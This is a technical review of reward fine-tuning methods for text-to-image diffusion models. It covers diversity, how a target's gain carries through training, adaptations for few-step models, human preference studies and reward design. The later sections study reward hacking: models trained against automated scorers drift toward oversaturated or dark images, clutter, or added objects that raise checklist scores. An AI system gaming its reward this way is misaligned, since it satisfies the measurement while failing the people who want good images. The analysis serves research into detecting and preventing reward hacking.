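| Reward and method | Reward | Reward with RefMix | Diversity | Diversity with RefMix |
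|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, DiffusionNFT | 0.781 | 0.811 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| GenEval, AWM | 0.815 | 0.799 | 0.049 | 0.132 |
| GenEval, RAM | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.059 | 0.101 |
| Text rendering, DiffusionNFT | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.102 | 0.114 |
| Text rendering, AWM | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.157 | 0.167 |
| Text rendering, RAM | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.089 | 0.115 |
| PickScore, DiffusionNFT | 22.56 | 22.54 | 0.084 | 0.099 |
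| PickScore, AWM | 22.56 | 22.61 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| PickScore, RAM | 22.77 | 22.77 | 0.077 | 0.086 |

Diversity rose in all nine cases, and the reward fell noticeably only for AWM on GenEval. On text rendering, CLIPScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score all fell, so the added diversity there came with some loss of quality.

In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues generated images without the reference's help. The DiffusionNFT model trained with RefMix produced less varied images than the ordinary one on all three rewards. On GenEval, its diversity was 0.076 against 0.100, although its score was higher (0.769 against 0.718).

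The variety in generated images must therefore come from the reference's early steps, which an ordinary fine-tuned model can also use. Training with RefMix still helps, because the model learns to complete layouts that the reference produced. Kim and colleagues gave reference steps to two DiffusionNFT models, one trained with RefMix and one without. At the same reward, the model trained with RefMix had 12% more diversity on PickScore, 44% more on GenEval and 40% more on text rendering.

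The current model needed to take part in completing the pictures. Kim and colleagues also tried a bank of 48 finished images per prompt, which the pretrained reference model had made in advance. Drawing 18 images of each group from this bank cut DiffusionNFT's GenEval score from 0.718 to 0.334 and its text-rendering score from 0.933 to zero. The model's error in fitting these images grew to almost ten times its error on its own images. Using only the better half of the bank and replacing it every five updates removed this difference, but the GenEval score reached only 0.565. It rose to 0.684 when the team also stopped the rewards from favouring one source over the other.

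Kim and colleagues also tested a diversity bonus with DiffusionNFT, which made images more varied but lowered the GenEval reward. Passaro and colleagues found more variety at the same reward. The results may differ because Passaro and colleagues let each run continue until it reached a chosen score, while Kim and colleagues compared models after about 30 updates, which puts slower-learning methods at a disadvantage. The short runs also limit what can be concluded from the RefMix results, because their GenEval scores are around 0.8, well below the 0.95 at which Passaro and colleagues measured the large losses of variety.

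## How much of a target's promised gain survives training

An intermediate target specifies a better prediction at one noisy state, but users benefit only if the updated network makes better pictures from pure noise. The target's gain can shrink or vanish before it reaches those pictures. Most methods can't show where the gain is lost because they turn the reward into a weight update in a single calculation. DiffusionOPSD finishes building its targets before it updates the network, so *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* reports separate measurements for the targets and the update.

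### Four ways to measure the gain

Let y₀ be the old model's clean-output prediction at a noisy latent z, and let y₊ be the target. The continuation reward F(y) measures what a prediction y leads to. The sampler takes its next step as if the network had predicted y, the old model carries out the remaining steps, and the scorer rates the finished image. This gives four gains:

1. The local gain is r(y₊) − r(y₀), the rise in the score of the predicted clean image.
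2. The target gain is F(y₊) − F(y₀), the rise in the final reward if the sampler uses the target exactly.
3. The realized gain is F(ŷ) − F(y₀), where ŷ is the network's prediction at the same state after the update.
4. The fresh-rollout gain is the rise in average reward when the updated model generates whole images from pure noise.

The target gain can be much smaller than the local gain because the sampler uses each prediction for only one step. Going from σ = 0.25 to 0.15, a change d in the prediction moves the next latent by (1 − 0.15/0.25)d = 0.4d. The old model's remaining steps then build on this change or undo it. In the earlier example with normally distributed data and the reward r(y) = y, a target 0.1 above the prediction has a local gain of 0.1 but a target gain of only 0.046, even if the old model is exact and takes very small steps from σ = 0.15 onward.

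The realized gain can differ from the target gain because the optimizer changes predictions only by updating the network's weights. The network uses these weights at every state, so the new prediction may fall short of the target, overshoot it or move in a different direction.

The realized gain is measured with the updated network at only one step and the old model at all the others. In a fresh rollout, the updated network makes every prediction, so it reaches different noisy states. Its changes at successive steps can cancel or reinforce one another, so the fresh-rollout gain may be smaller or larger than the realized gain.

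### How far a step can safely go

A short enough step along the reward gradient must raise the local score, provided that the gradient doesn't change too abruptly. Let g be the slope of the reward at y₀ in the direction of its gradient, and suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. After a distance s, the slope is still at least g − Ls. Adding up these slopes over a step of length h gives

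local gain ≥ hg − Lh²/2

With g = 2 and L = 10, a step of 0.1 raises the score by at least 0.15. The guaranteed gain is largest at a step of 0.2, where it is also 0.2. It falls to zero at a step of 0.4, and larger steps could lower the score.

DiffusionOPSD normally divides the step in two and recomputes the gradient halfway, which halves the curvature term. This improves the guarantee only if the slope stays steep enough. In the example, the slope could have fallen to 1.5 by the halfway point, which would leave the guaranteed gain at 0.15. Recomputing the gradient also made little difference in a test on CLIPScore, where Zhou and colleagues found that one-step targets came within 0.4% of the score for two-step targets and cut training time by 30.5%.

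The target gain has a similar bound, but the local gradient must also point in roughly the same direction as the gradient of F. Their cosine, κ, measures this agreement. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The bound is

target gain ≥ hκg_F − L_F h²/2

where g_F and L_F are the slope and curvature limit for F. If these are again 2 and 10, a step of 0.1 guarantees a gain of 0.078 when κ = 0.64. When κ = 0.14, the right-hand side is −0.022, so the bound no longer guarantees any gain.

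Both bounds require smooth rewards, at least near the step. Object counts and edit distances change in jumps, so the bounds don't apply to them. Neural scorers may be smooth enough, but Zhou and colleagues report measurements only of κ, not L or L_F. The bounds explain why a shorter step is safer, but they don't show that the method's 10% limit is short enough. They also cover only the target, not the weight update.

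### Conservative updates in reinforcement learning

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) treats a closely related problem for policies in general. It estimates a new policy's return, meaning its total reward, from the states that the old policy visits. The estimate doesn't account for new actions leading to new states, much as the target gain is calculated with the old model completing the rollout. A small enough policy change that raises the estimate also raises the true return, but this alone doesn't determine how small the change must be.

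An older method by Kakade and Langford, conservative policy iteration, provides an answer for one kind of update. The new policy acts like a better policy with probability λ and like the old one the rest of the time. In the simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give,

true return ≥ estimated return − 2εγλ²/(1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed, and ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the better policy's average advantage.

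Suppose γ = 0.9 and the better policy has an average advantage of 0.1 at every state. Switching to it completely has an estimated gain of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Mixing it in with probability λ has an estimated gain of λ and a penalty of 18λ². The guaranteed gain, λ − 18λ², is highest at λ = 1/36, where it is about 0.014.

Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any new policy by replacing λ with the largest difference between the old and new action probabilities at any state, with a larger constant. The theoretical penalty would make the steps very small, so their practical method, TRPO, maximizes the estimate within a trust region, which is a fixed limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. TRPO limits the average divergence over the visited states, although the theorem uses the maximum over all states. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proved a bound that uses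 an average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that a trust-region step can still reduce the return, but by at most an amount that depends on the limit.

Zhou and colleagues describe their targets as a conservative update in this tradition. But the guarantees do not carry over, because a trust region limits how much the policy itself changes, while DiffusionOPSD limits only the distance from the old prediction to the target. The bounds also compare action probabilities, and a deterministic sampler has only one possible action at each state. If the predictions of two such samplers differ even slightly, the samplers have no actions in common and the penalty is at its maximum. The clipping in Flow-GRPO is closer to a trust region because it acts on the changed step probabilities.

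### How shared weights distort the targets

Even a perfect set of targets can produce the wrong changes, because an update for one state also alters the predictions at others. For a small update, Zhou and colleagues give the approximation

change at state s ≈ step size × Σᵢ K(s, i) · dᵢ

The sum runs over all training states i, and dᵢ is the displacement from the old prediction to the target at state i. The overlap K(s, i) describes how strongly a weight change that moves the prediction at i toward its target also moves the prediction at s. It depends on the derivatives of both predictions with respect to the weights, and on how the optimizer rescales the gradient.

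As an invented example, take two states, A and B, with one-dimensional predictions. The target is +1 above the old prediction at A and 0.6 below it at B. Each state has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, and the step size is 0.5. The realized changes are

A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = +0.35

B: 0.5 × (−0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = −0.05

Without the overlap, the changes would be +0.5 and −0.3. The overlap removes less than a third of A's change and five-sixths of B's. If B's target had been only 0.4 below its old prediction, the update would have moved B up by 0.05, away from its target. A third state with no target and an overlap of 0.5 with both A and B moves by 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. In a real network, each prediction has many coordinates, and the overlap can also rotate a target's direction.

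Further updates toward the same targets would gradually correct the distortion. After a second update in this example, the changes are +0.54 and −0.16. But DiffusionOPSD makes only one update before it collects new states and builds new targets, so much of each intended shift does not happen. In its main test, targets could differ from the old prediction by up to 10% of that prediction's length, but 95% of the actual shifts were no longer than 1.8%. Such short steps make overshooting less likely, but they also slow progress per update.

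### What one update achieved

Zhou and colleagues ran this test on 512 prompts not used for training. They started from models that had completed 50 updates and chose states near σ = 0.28 on SD3.5-M and σ = 0.27 on Z-Image-Turbo.

They first compared the local reward gradient with the gradient of the continuation reward. On SD3.5-M, the average cosine was above 0.64 for CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, and the cosine was positive on more than 91% of queries with each scorer. On Z-Image-Turbo, the cosine was 0.76. At σ = 0.90, it dropped to 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. Random directions in such a large latent space would have a cosine very close to zero, so the local gradient still contained some information, but most of it pointed in other directions. This supports building the targets at low noise levels, but the evidence does not extend to the early steps, which determine the layout.

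The next test compared four training signals at the same SD3.5-M states. Each model made one update, scaled so the predictions moved equally far overall. The table's second column gives the share of queries with a positive realized gain. Drift is the average change at states outside the training batch.

| Training signal | Continuation reward rose | Drift at other states | Change in reward of fresh rollouts |
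|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | 41.8% | 0.00029 | −0.0071 |
| ReFL | 93.0% | 0.00014 | – |
| Fixed targets without a length limit | 89.3% | 0.00013 | – |
| DiffusionOPSD | 94.3% | 0.00014 | +0.0045 |

With DiffusionOPSD, most updates that helped at one state also helped complete rollouts. The reward of images generated from pure noise in 40 steps rose on 93.9% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues sorted the prompts into four groups by the continuation gain measured before the update. The fresh-rollout gain rose from each group to the next, which suggests that the target gain is useful for predicting real improvement. With DiffusionNFT, all four groups lost reward.

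DiffusionOPSD and ReFL differ here by only 1.3 percentage points, or about seven prompts, and ReFL has no fresh-rollout result to compare. DiffusionOPSD's advantage over a whole run must therefore build up over several updates. This fits the evidence on its EMA anchor, which has little effect until the network has moved away from it.

The comparison with DiffusionNFT is less fair. Even before the update, all of its individual targets lay outside the 10% limit and lowered the continuation reward. But DiffusionNFT does not need each target to be good, because it relies on averaging over many images and noise levels. A single update at one low noise level allows little averaging. Zheng and colleagues had also found that training with extra weight on low noise levels made DiffusionNFT collapse.

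In Zhou and colleagues' own full training runs, however, 100 updates of DiffusionNFT raised all ten rewards on SD3.5-M, including CLIPScore from 0.237 to 0.298. A loss after one update in this audit therefore can't show that the method fails on that model. The audit is better evidence that reward-gradient targets are reliable at low noise than that training on finished images is unreliable in general. Both DiffusionOPSD and the audit need a differentiable reward to build and check the gradient direction, so neither provides evidence about using GenEval or OCR accuracy as training rewards.

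A separate ablation on SD3.5-M extended part of the test to 50 updates, with CLIPScore as the reward. Training with both positive and negative reward-gradient targets raised the held-out score by 34.3%, to 6.6% above the score reached with positive targets alone. Random directions of the same length changed the score by at most 3.8%, and displacements toward the finished images lowered it by 47.7%.

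The source of the noisy states affected the score much less than the direction of the targets did. States from the model's own rollouts gave a score 3.9% higher than states made by adding noise to finished images. The earlier calculation for ten-step sampling also suggests a modest difference, since the two kinds of state have nearly the same spread at that number of steps.

### What happened over longer runs

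A model can improve with each early update and still lose the gain later. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues divided the gain at the end of a run by the highest gain during it. If a score starts at 20, peaks at 25 and ends at 24, the run keeps 80% of its peak gain. The two versions of DiffusionOPSD kept medians of 98% and 100%, at least 13 percentage points more than Flow-GRPO, and ReFL's worst runs fell about 20 points short.

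The comparison with Flow-GRPO is hard to interpret because its gains over 100 updates were small, so random variation in the score makes up a larger share of its peak gain. A high percentage also shows only that the training reward stayed high, which can happen when a model exploits a flaw in the scorer.

The clearest failure in Zhou and colleagues' runs came from fine-tuning Z-Image-Turbo with DiffusionNFT, which left it scoring lower than before on eight of ten rewards. ImageReward fell from 0.96 to 0.58 and DeQA from 4.44 to 3.37, and only CLIPScore and the aesthetic score rose. Reward hacking doesn't explain these drops, because it would have raised the scores used for training. GenEval accuracy also fell by 9.5%, whereas DiffusionOPSD raised it by 4.5%.

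A model trained with classifier-free guidance (CFG) can lose part of its gain when used without it, even if training succeeded. Training with CFG constrains only the guided velocity, g·v_prompt + (1 − g)·v_no prompt, and not its two parts separately. For example, if the target requires the guided velocity to rise by 1 at g = 4.5, the network can raise the prompt velocity by 0.50 and the no-prompt velocity by about 0.36. Users who then generate images without guidance get only the 0.50 rise.

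In Zhou and colleagues' test, training with guidance lowered scores by up to 15.7% when they sampled without it. Models trained without guidance remained effective at every guidance scale tested, and scored up to 1.6% higher even at the scale used for guided training.

### Adapting the targets to few-step models

*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explains more specifically why methods built for many-step models can fail on few-step ones. An ordinary flow model predicts the velocity at the current noise level σ. Many few-step models instead predict the average velocity from σ down to a lower level τ, so that one large jump lands in the right place.

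The endpoint of a single jump and the clean-output prediction can differ considerably. Suppose the velocity along a one-dimensional sampling path is 2σ, and the latent at σ = 0.8 is z = 1. The average velocity from σ = 0.8 to σ = 0 is 0.8, so a single jump lands at 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, the correct endpoint. The velocity at σ = 0.8 is 1.6, which gives a clean-output prediction of 1 − 0.8 × 1.6 = −0.28. This prediction is the average of all the clean latents that fit z, and DiffusionNFT's theory requires it. Using 0.36 instead adds an error of 0.64 to the comparison with each finished image, and averaging over more images does not remove it.

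Lin and colleagues recover the current velocity from the average velocity u with an identity:

v = u + (σ − τ) · du/dσ

The derivative follows the sampling path and keeps τ fixed. In the example, u equals σ when τ = 0, so its derivative is 1 and the formula gives 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. For a real network, one approach in the paper estimates the derivative by running the old model at two nearby noise levels. The other avoids the derivative by training a second network on the generated images to predict the current velocity, but that network must be updated as the generator changes.

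The choice of τ during training also matters. Lin and colleagues' four-step sampler moves through the noise levels 1, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so only its last jump ends at a clean latent. Training with τ = 0 alone would train only that jump directly, and the other three could improve only through the shared weights. They therefore draw τ at random between 0 and σ for most training examples.

DiffusionOPSD needs less adaptation. Its displacement runs from the model's prediction to an improved version of that prediction, so the correction for the average velocity shifts both ends equally and cancels. The correction remains in DiffusionNFT, where the displacement runs from a prediction to a finished image. This may explain the different results on Z-Image-Turbo, although Lin and colleagues ran their image experiments on a four-step version of SD3.5-M instead.

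They applied Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT to that generator, both unchanged and adapted. All three methods reached a higher best score on GenEval2, a held-out benchmark, when adapted. Across their image and video experiments, methods that use the reward gradient worked best when the gradient was available and practical to compute. For other rewards, the adapted versions of DiffusionNFT generally reached high scores in relatively few iterations. Training on finished images can therefore work for few-step models if the method accounts for what the network predicts.

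In these experiments, Lin and colleagues build DiffusionOPSD's targets at re-noised images instead of states from the rollout, so the replication is not exact. Their version of ReFL also takes its gradient at the old model's prediction, which makes it a form of DiffusionOPSD with one upward step and no pull toward that prediction. Even this simple version was a strong baseline, so the reward gradient probably explains much of both methods' success.

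Sampling the trained models with more steps than in training did not consistently improve average scores, although some pictures looked better with two to four times as many steps.

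## Whether higher scores mean better images

A score that is still higher at the end of training doesn't necessarily mean the images are better. If the gain comes from reward hacking, the images may even get worse.

### What reward hacking looks like

How the images get worse depends on the reward. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the DVOC group) used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev on several rewards. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160 and colours became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that rates images, the score also rose as the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

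Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, saw different faults in FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model that they trained with DiffusionNFT. A reward based only on people's votes led to generic decoration and missing content. A checklist of the prompt's requirements alone washed out detail and lost requested styles. Together, the two rewards recovered the requested content but cluttered the picture with extra objects. For a prompt in which children's toys were to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table, probably because a solid toy is easier to recognize when scoring the checklist than one made of steam.

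Other methods have produced other faults. *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* shows sample images from ReFL with oversaturated colour and too much fine texture, and samples from DiffusionNFT that leave out requested attributes. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a drift penalty, the model's images converged on a single style.

### Why quality can fall while the score rises

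Training on an inaccurate score can still improve images. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and both vary equally from image to image. An image that scores 2 points above the mean will then, on average, have true quality 1 point above the mean. Training toward high scores would therefore raise quality, but only by half as much as it raised the scores.

Image quality falls when the score keeps rewarding a change that has stopped helping. As an invented example, let s be how much stronger a picture's colours are than at a drab starting point. People rate the picture s − s²/2, and the scorer rates it s − s²/8. People's ratings peak at s = 1, but the score keeps rising until s = 4.

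| Colour strength s | Scorer's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.88 | −1.50 |

If ordinary pictures have an s of at most 0.25, the scorer looks almost perfect on them. Training then raises s toward 4, where the scorer's rating peaks, but people's ratings peak at an s of 1. Both ratings rise until s reaches 1, so an early check would not reveal the problem.

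Real preference scorers have a similar weakness. They are trained on pictures from existing generators, which include few of the unusual pictures that heavy training can produce. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on preference alone, the reward kept rising after quality had levelled off and begun to fall. This happened with both PickScore and a preference model they had trained themselves.

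### Flow-GRPO's claim of very little hacking

Liu and colleagues report "very little reward hacking" in their Flow-GRPO runs. To check for it, they tracked each task's own accuracy and also scored images from DrawBench prompts with the aesthetic score, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. All four scores stayed about the same or improved.

The claim depends on the KL penalty. Without it, the GenEval run lost much of its DeQA score. The team tuned the penalty's weight to keep the divergence from the pretrained model small and nearly constant during training. The penalty did more than early stopping would have, because with longer training the penalized model matched the unpenalized model's reward while keeping its own image quality.

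A later evaluation by Zhou and colleagues supports the claim for GenEval. They tested a released Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained for more than 5,000 updates, a count that matches the GenEval run. The checkpoint scores 5.32 on aesthetics and 4.01 on DeQA, compared with 5.36 and 4.04 for guided SD3.5-M. Its ImageReward score is higher, at 1.06 compared with 0.85.

However, none of the four checks measures variety, so they did not detect that the PickScore run without a penalty produced images in a single style. UnifiedReward is also poor at detecting some visible faults, since its score rose as the pictures in the *Pref-GRPO* experiment, which also used Flow-GRPO, turned dark. The finding of very little hacking therefore applies to three rewards on SD3.5-M with a tuned penalty, not to every reward used with Flow-GRPO.

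### When tiny score differences become large advantages

Wang and colleagues blame part of the problem on Flow-GRPO dividing by the group's standard deviation when it computes advantages. In the earlier example, rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 became advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 become exactly the same advantages, even if the differences are just noise in the scorer.

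The gradient contains the factor 1/σ_r, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the group's scores, so scores that lie very close together still produce full-sized updates. Wang and colleagues call this the illusory advantage. In their runs, HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and training on HPSv2 went wrong sooner, as this account predicts.

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with comparisons. A judge called UnifiedReward-Think looks at every pair of images from the same prompt and picks the better one. An image's reward is its win rate:

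w = number of comparisons won / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group. Flow-GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages as before. An image that beats five of the other seven in a group of eight has a reward of 0.71.

The table shows results on FLUX.1-dev. UniGenBench, from the same paper, has 600 prompts. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each picture against one to five requirements.

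| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
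| Pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

In the HPSv2 row, the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, none of which was used in training. Yet its images tend to be oversaturated, and it follows prompts less well on both benchmarks. Its UniGenBench style score fell from 83.90 to 75.20. Scorers trained on similar data can miss the same flaws, so their agreement is weaker evidence of image quality than it seems.

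The row with converted scores isolates the effect of the conversion, because it keeps the UnifiedReward scorer and changes only how training uses its scores. The conversion accounts for 12% of Pref-GRPO's UniGenBench gain over score training and 26% of its GenEval gain. The rest came with the new judge. Wang and colleagues nevertheless regard the switch to relative comparisons as the main source of stability, because it greatly reduced the dark drift in their sample images, though they don't measure that reduction.

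Their explanation of why win rates help is also incomplete. They argue that win rates spread out more than scores, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. In the near-tied group above, a consistent judge would give win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages would again be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates do remove the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, one unusually high score can give an image an advantage of 2.65, while the top image in a strict ranking gets 1.53.

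Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch addresses the amplification more directly. If that standard deviation were 0.02, the advantages in the near-tied group would range only from −0.075 to 0.075. Ban and colleagues divide by the batch's standard deviation in their DiffusionNFT training, but they still found that optimizing preference alone lowered quality. So illusory advantages may speed up reward hacking, but they can't be its only cause. Similarly, Wang and colleagues argue that clipping advantages slows the drift toward a scorer's biases but doesn't remove it.

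Pairwise judging takes more computation. It raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen. The method tolerated some errors by the judge. When Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of its decisions, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92.

The benchmark somewhat favours the method because the same automated pipeline wrote the benchmark prompts and the training prompts, but the method also improved scores on GenEval. People only checked the evaluator and did not compare the trained models' images. Gemini, the evaluator, agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 requirements.

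### Scorers that took no part in training

The joint runs by Zhou and colleagues on PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 are more informative about reward hacking than their single-reward runs, because each produces one model that every scorer rates. In the table, the pointwise and pairwise judges are ByteDance's internal vision-language models. The pairwise value is the estimated probability of preferring the picture to Seedream's.

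| SD3.5-M version | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | DeQA | Pointwise judge | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no CFG | 20.51 | 0.237 | 0.204 | −6.47 | 3.30 | 0.026 | 0.069 |
| Untrained, with CFG | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 | 2.69 | 4.04 | 0.136 | 0.290 |
| Flow-GRPO, over 5,000 updates | 22.51 | 0.293 | 0.274 | 2.65 | 4.01 | 0.181 | 0.388 |
| DiffusionNFT, joint | 23.62 | 0.294 | 0.340 | 8.36 | 4.32 | 0.150 | 0.294 |
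| DRaFT, joint | 23.83 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 6.10 | 3.24 | 0.123 | 0.247 |
| ReFL, joint | 22.61 | 0.264 | 0.302 | 4.67 | 3.57 | 0.090 | 0.176 |
| DiffusionOPSD, joint | 25.51 | 0.333 | 0.389 | 12.75 | 4.40 | 0.170 | 0.345 |

DRaFT beats the guided base model on all three training scores, but its DeQA score is lower (3.24 against 4.04), as are its ratings from both vision-language judges. Its HPSv3 score is higher (6.10 against 2.69), so DRaFT would have looked like a clear success if HPSv3 had been the only independent check.

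Zhou and colleagues sampled the DRaFT model without guidance, which affects how to interpret its fall in DeQA. The unguided base model scores 3.30, so DRaFT training barely changed the measured distortion. Training with DiffusionNFT or DiffusionOPSD removed much of that distortion, as guidance does.

DiffusionOPSD leads the table on the three training scores and also on HPSv3 and DeQA. On the two vision-language judges, it scores higher than the guided base model but lower than the Flow-GRPO checkpoint (0.170 against 0.181, and 0.345 against 0.388), even though that checkpoint is 3 points behind on PickScore and 10 behind on HPSv3. Flow-GRPO's training on GenEval may explain the difference, since it would have taught the model to put the right objects in the right places, and the pointwise judge rates how well a picture matches its prompt as well as its quality. However, outside researchers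 can't examine the two judges. The comparison also slightly favours Flow-GRPO because its checkpoint kept its released settings, which include guidance.

DiffusionOPSD makes better pictures if visual appeal matters most, and Flow-GRPO may make better ones if accuracy does, so no weighting of these scorers would settle which model is better.

### How the starting point sets the size of a gain

The size of a reported improvement also depends on whether the baseline used guidance. DiffusionNFT raises the GenEval score from 0.24 without guidance to 0.98, a gain of 74 percentage points, while Flow-GRPO raises it from 0.63 with guidance to 0.95, a gain of 32. Measured from the same guided baseline of 0.63, DiffusionNFT's gain is 35 points.

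Gains in quality scores also depend on whether the base model uses guidance. DiffusionOPSD's joint model scores 1.10 higher on DeQA than the unguided base model, but only 0.36 higher than the guided one. Percentage gains can be even more misleading, especially for HPSv3, where the unguided base model's score is below zero.

An unguided baseline is still fair for some purposes. A fine-tuned model that works without guidance takes about half as much computation to sample as a guided one, and comparing it with the original unguided model measures what training gained at that level of computation. But users could already have had the guided model's results without any fine-tuning, so both baseline scores are needed to distinguish the gain from training from what guidance already offered.

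Guidance during training causes a different problem, the loss of part of the gain in unguided sampling described earlier. A short formula gives the error at any guidance scale. Let Δ_p and Δ_n be the changes that training makes to the predictions with and without the prompt. If they produce exactly the intended change at the training scale g_train, then at another scale g the result is off by

(g − g_train)(Δ_p − Δ_n)

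The error disappears only if training changed both predictions equally or if users keep the training scale. Suppose training at a scale of 4.5 is meant to change the guided prediction by 1. It could do this by leaving the prediction with the prompt unchanged and lowering the prediction without the prompt by 0.286. At a scale of 6, the guided prediction would then change by 1.43. At a scale of 1, which means no guidance, it would not change at all.

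The formula doesn't fully explain why the models that Zhou and colleagues trained without guidance also worked at guidance scales of 4.5 and 6. Unguided training doesn't constrain the prediction made without the prompt, so in theory the models could fail under guidance in the same way. Training may have moved the predictions with and without the prompt together, because they share weights.

### What people preferred

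Zhou and colleagues also ran a human study in which twelve annotators with a STEM education made 2,400 blinded pairwise comparisons of images. Half of the 200 prompts tested Z-Image-Turbo models trained on the pointwise judge, and the other half tested SD3.5-M models trained on HPSv2.1. DiffusionOPSD's win rates reached 90% over DiffusionNFT, 74% over Flow-GRPO and 63% over ReFL, with each tie counted as half a win.

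The annotators agreed reasonably well. Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. If there were two equally common answers, two annotators would agree on 81% of pairs.

The study is good evidence that DiffusionOPSD's higher scores don't come only from flaws in the scorers, but the headline figures make that evidence look stronger than it is. Each figure is the higher of the results on the two generators. DiffusionNFT had damaged Z-Image-Turbo, so it was easy to beat there, and Flow-GRPO had only 100 updates.

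ReFL is the strongest of the three baselines, and the result against it is the closest. If each baseline received an equal share of the judgments, the 63% is based on about 400 of them. These cover only 100 prompts, and several judgments of the same pair of images provide less information than the same number spread across different pairs. Counting each prompt as one observation gives a margin of error of up to 9 points.

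A second study compared the jointly trained SD3.5-M model, DiffusionOPSD, with guided SD3.5-M, DiffusionNFT, DRaFT, ReFL and DanceOPD, which combines several specialist models. It collected 1,500 human ratings for each of three qualities. DiffusionOPSD's win rates reached 78% for matching the prompt, 77% for image quality and 81% for realism. The realism ratings are useful because they address artefacts directly. But the study did not include the long-trained Flow-GRPO checkpoint that won on both internal judges, so the human ratings do not resolve the disagreement between the scorers.

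### Combining votes with checklists

No single reward covers everything people want from a picture, so Ban and colleagues combined several. Their work comes from Arena Intelligence, which runs a public leaderboard where people compare two images without knowing which models made them.

The first component is a preference model trained on about 5 million of these votes. It assigns each image a score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that people prefer one image to the other. The second is a faithfulness checklist. A language model breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, and a vision-language model answers them for the generated picture. Some questions depend on the answers to others, so if the picture has no dog, a question about the dog's colour automatically counts as failed.

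The third component penalizes unrequested additions. An image of a country road in an Impressionist style can reasonably include flowers, but one of a spaceship "with no background" should show only the spaceship. The team applies this constraint only to prompts that call for strict adherence, about 3,100 of the 10,000 used in training. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand as strict or not, and their labels matched the automatic classification 89.5% of the time.

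Adding the raw scores would let the one with the widest range dominate. The method first subtracts each component's batch mean and divides by its batch standard deviation. It then adds the results with equal weights:

R = z_preference + z_faithfulness + g · z_constraint

where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. DiffusionNFT converts R into the weight for each image as usual.

This first version produced two new kinds of reward hacking. In an audit of 205 pictures that had lost to the base model's, some contained unrequested, garbled lettering, and some looked photographic when the prompt asked for an illustration style. Ban and colleagues built a detector for each problem. The lettering detector examines a single picture, while the style detector compares the picture with the base model's output for the same prompt, because excessive realism is hard to judge in isolation.

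If a detector finds a fault that conflicts with the prompt, any positive preference term drops to zero, while negative terms stay the same. For example, a picture with terms of 1.5, 0.4 and −0.2 has a total of 1.7, which falls to −0.2 if the picture contains garbled lettering. A clean picture gets no bonus, so the model can't raise its reward just by passing the detectors' checks. A model trained with a bonus for clean pictures won 52.6% of comparisons with the base model, compared with 63.5% without the bonus.

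The final model averages the LoRA weights of two runs, one with the detectors and one without. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each FLUX.2-dev version won against the base model, according to two AI judges. Each version appears twice, once trained with Arena's preference model and once with PickScore instead.

| Rewards used | Gemini judge: Arena model | Gemini judge: PickScore | GPT-5.4 judge: Arena model | GPT-5.4 judge: PickScore |
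|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| With the constraint on strict prompts | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| With the detectors as well | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
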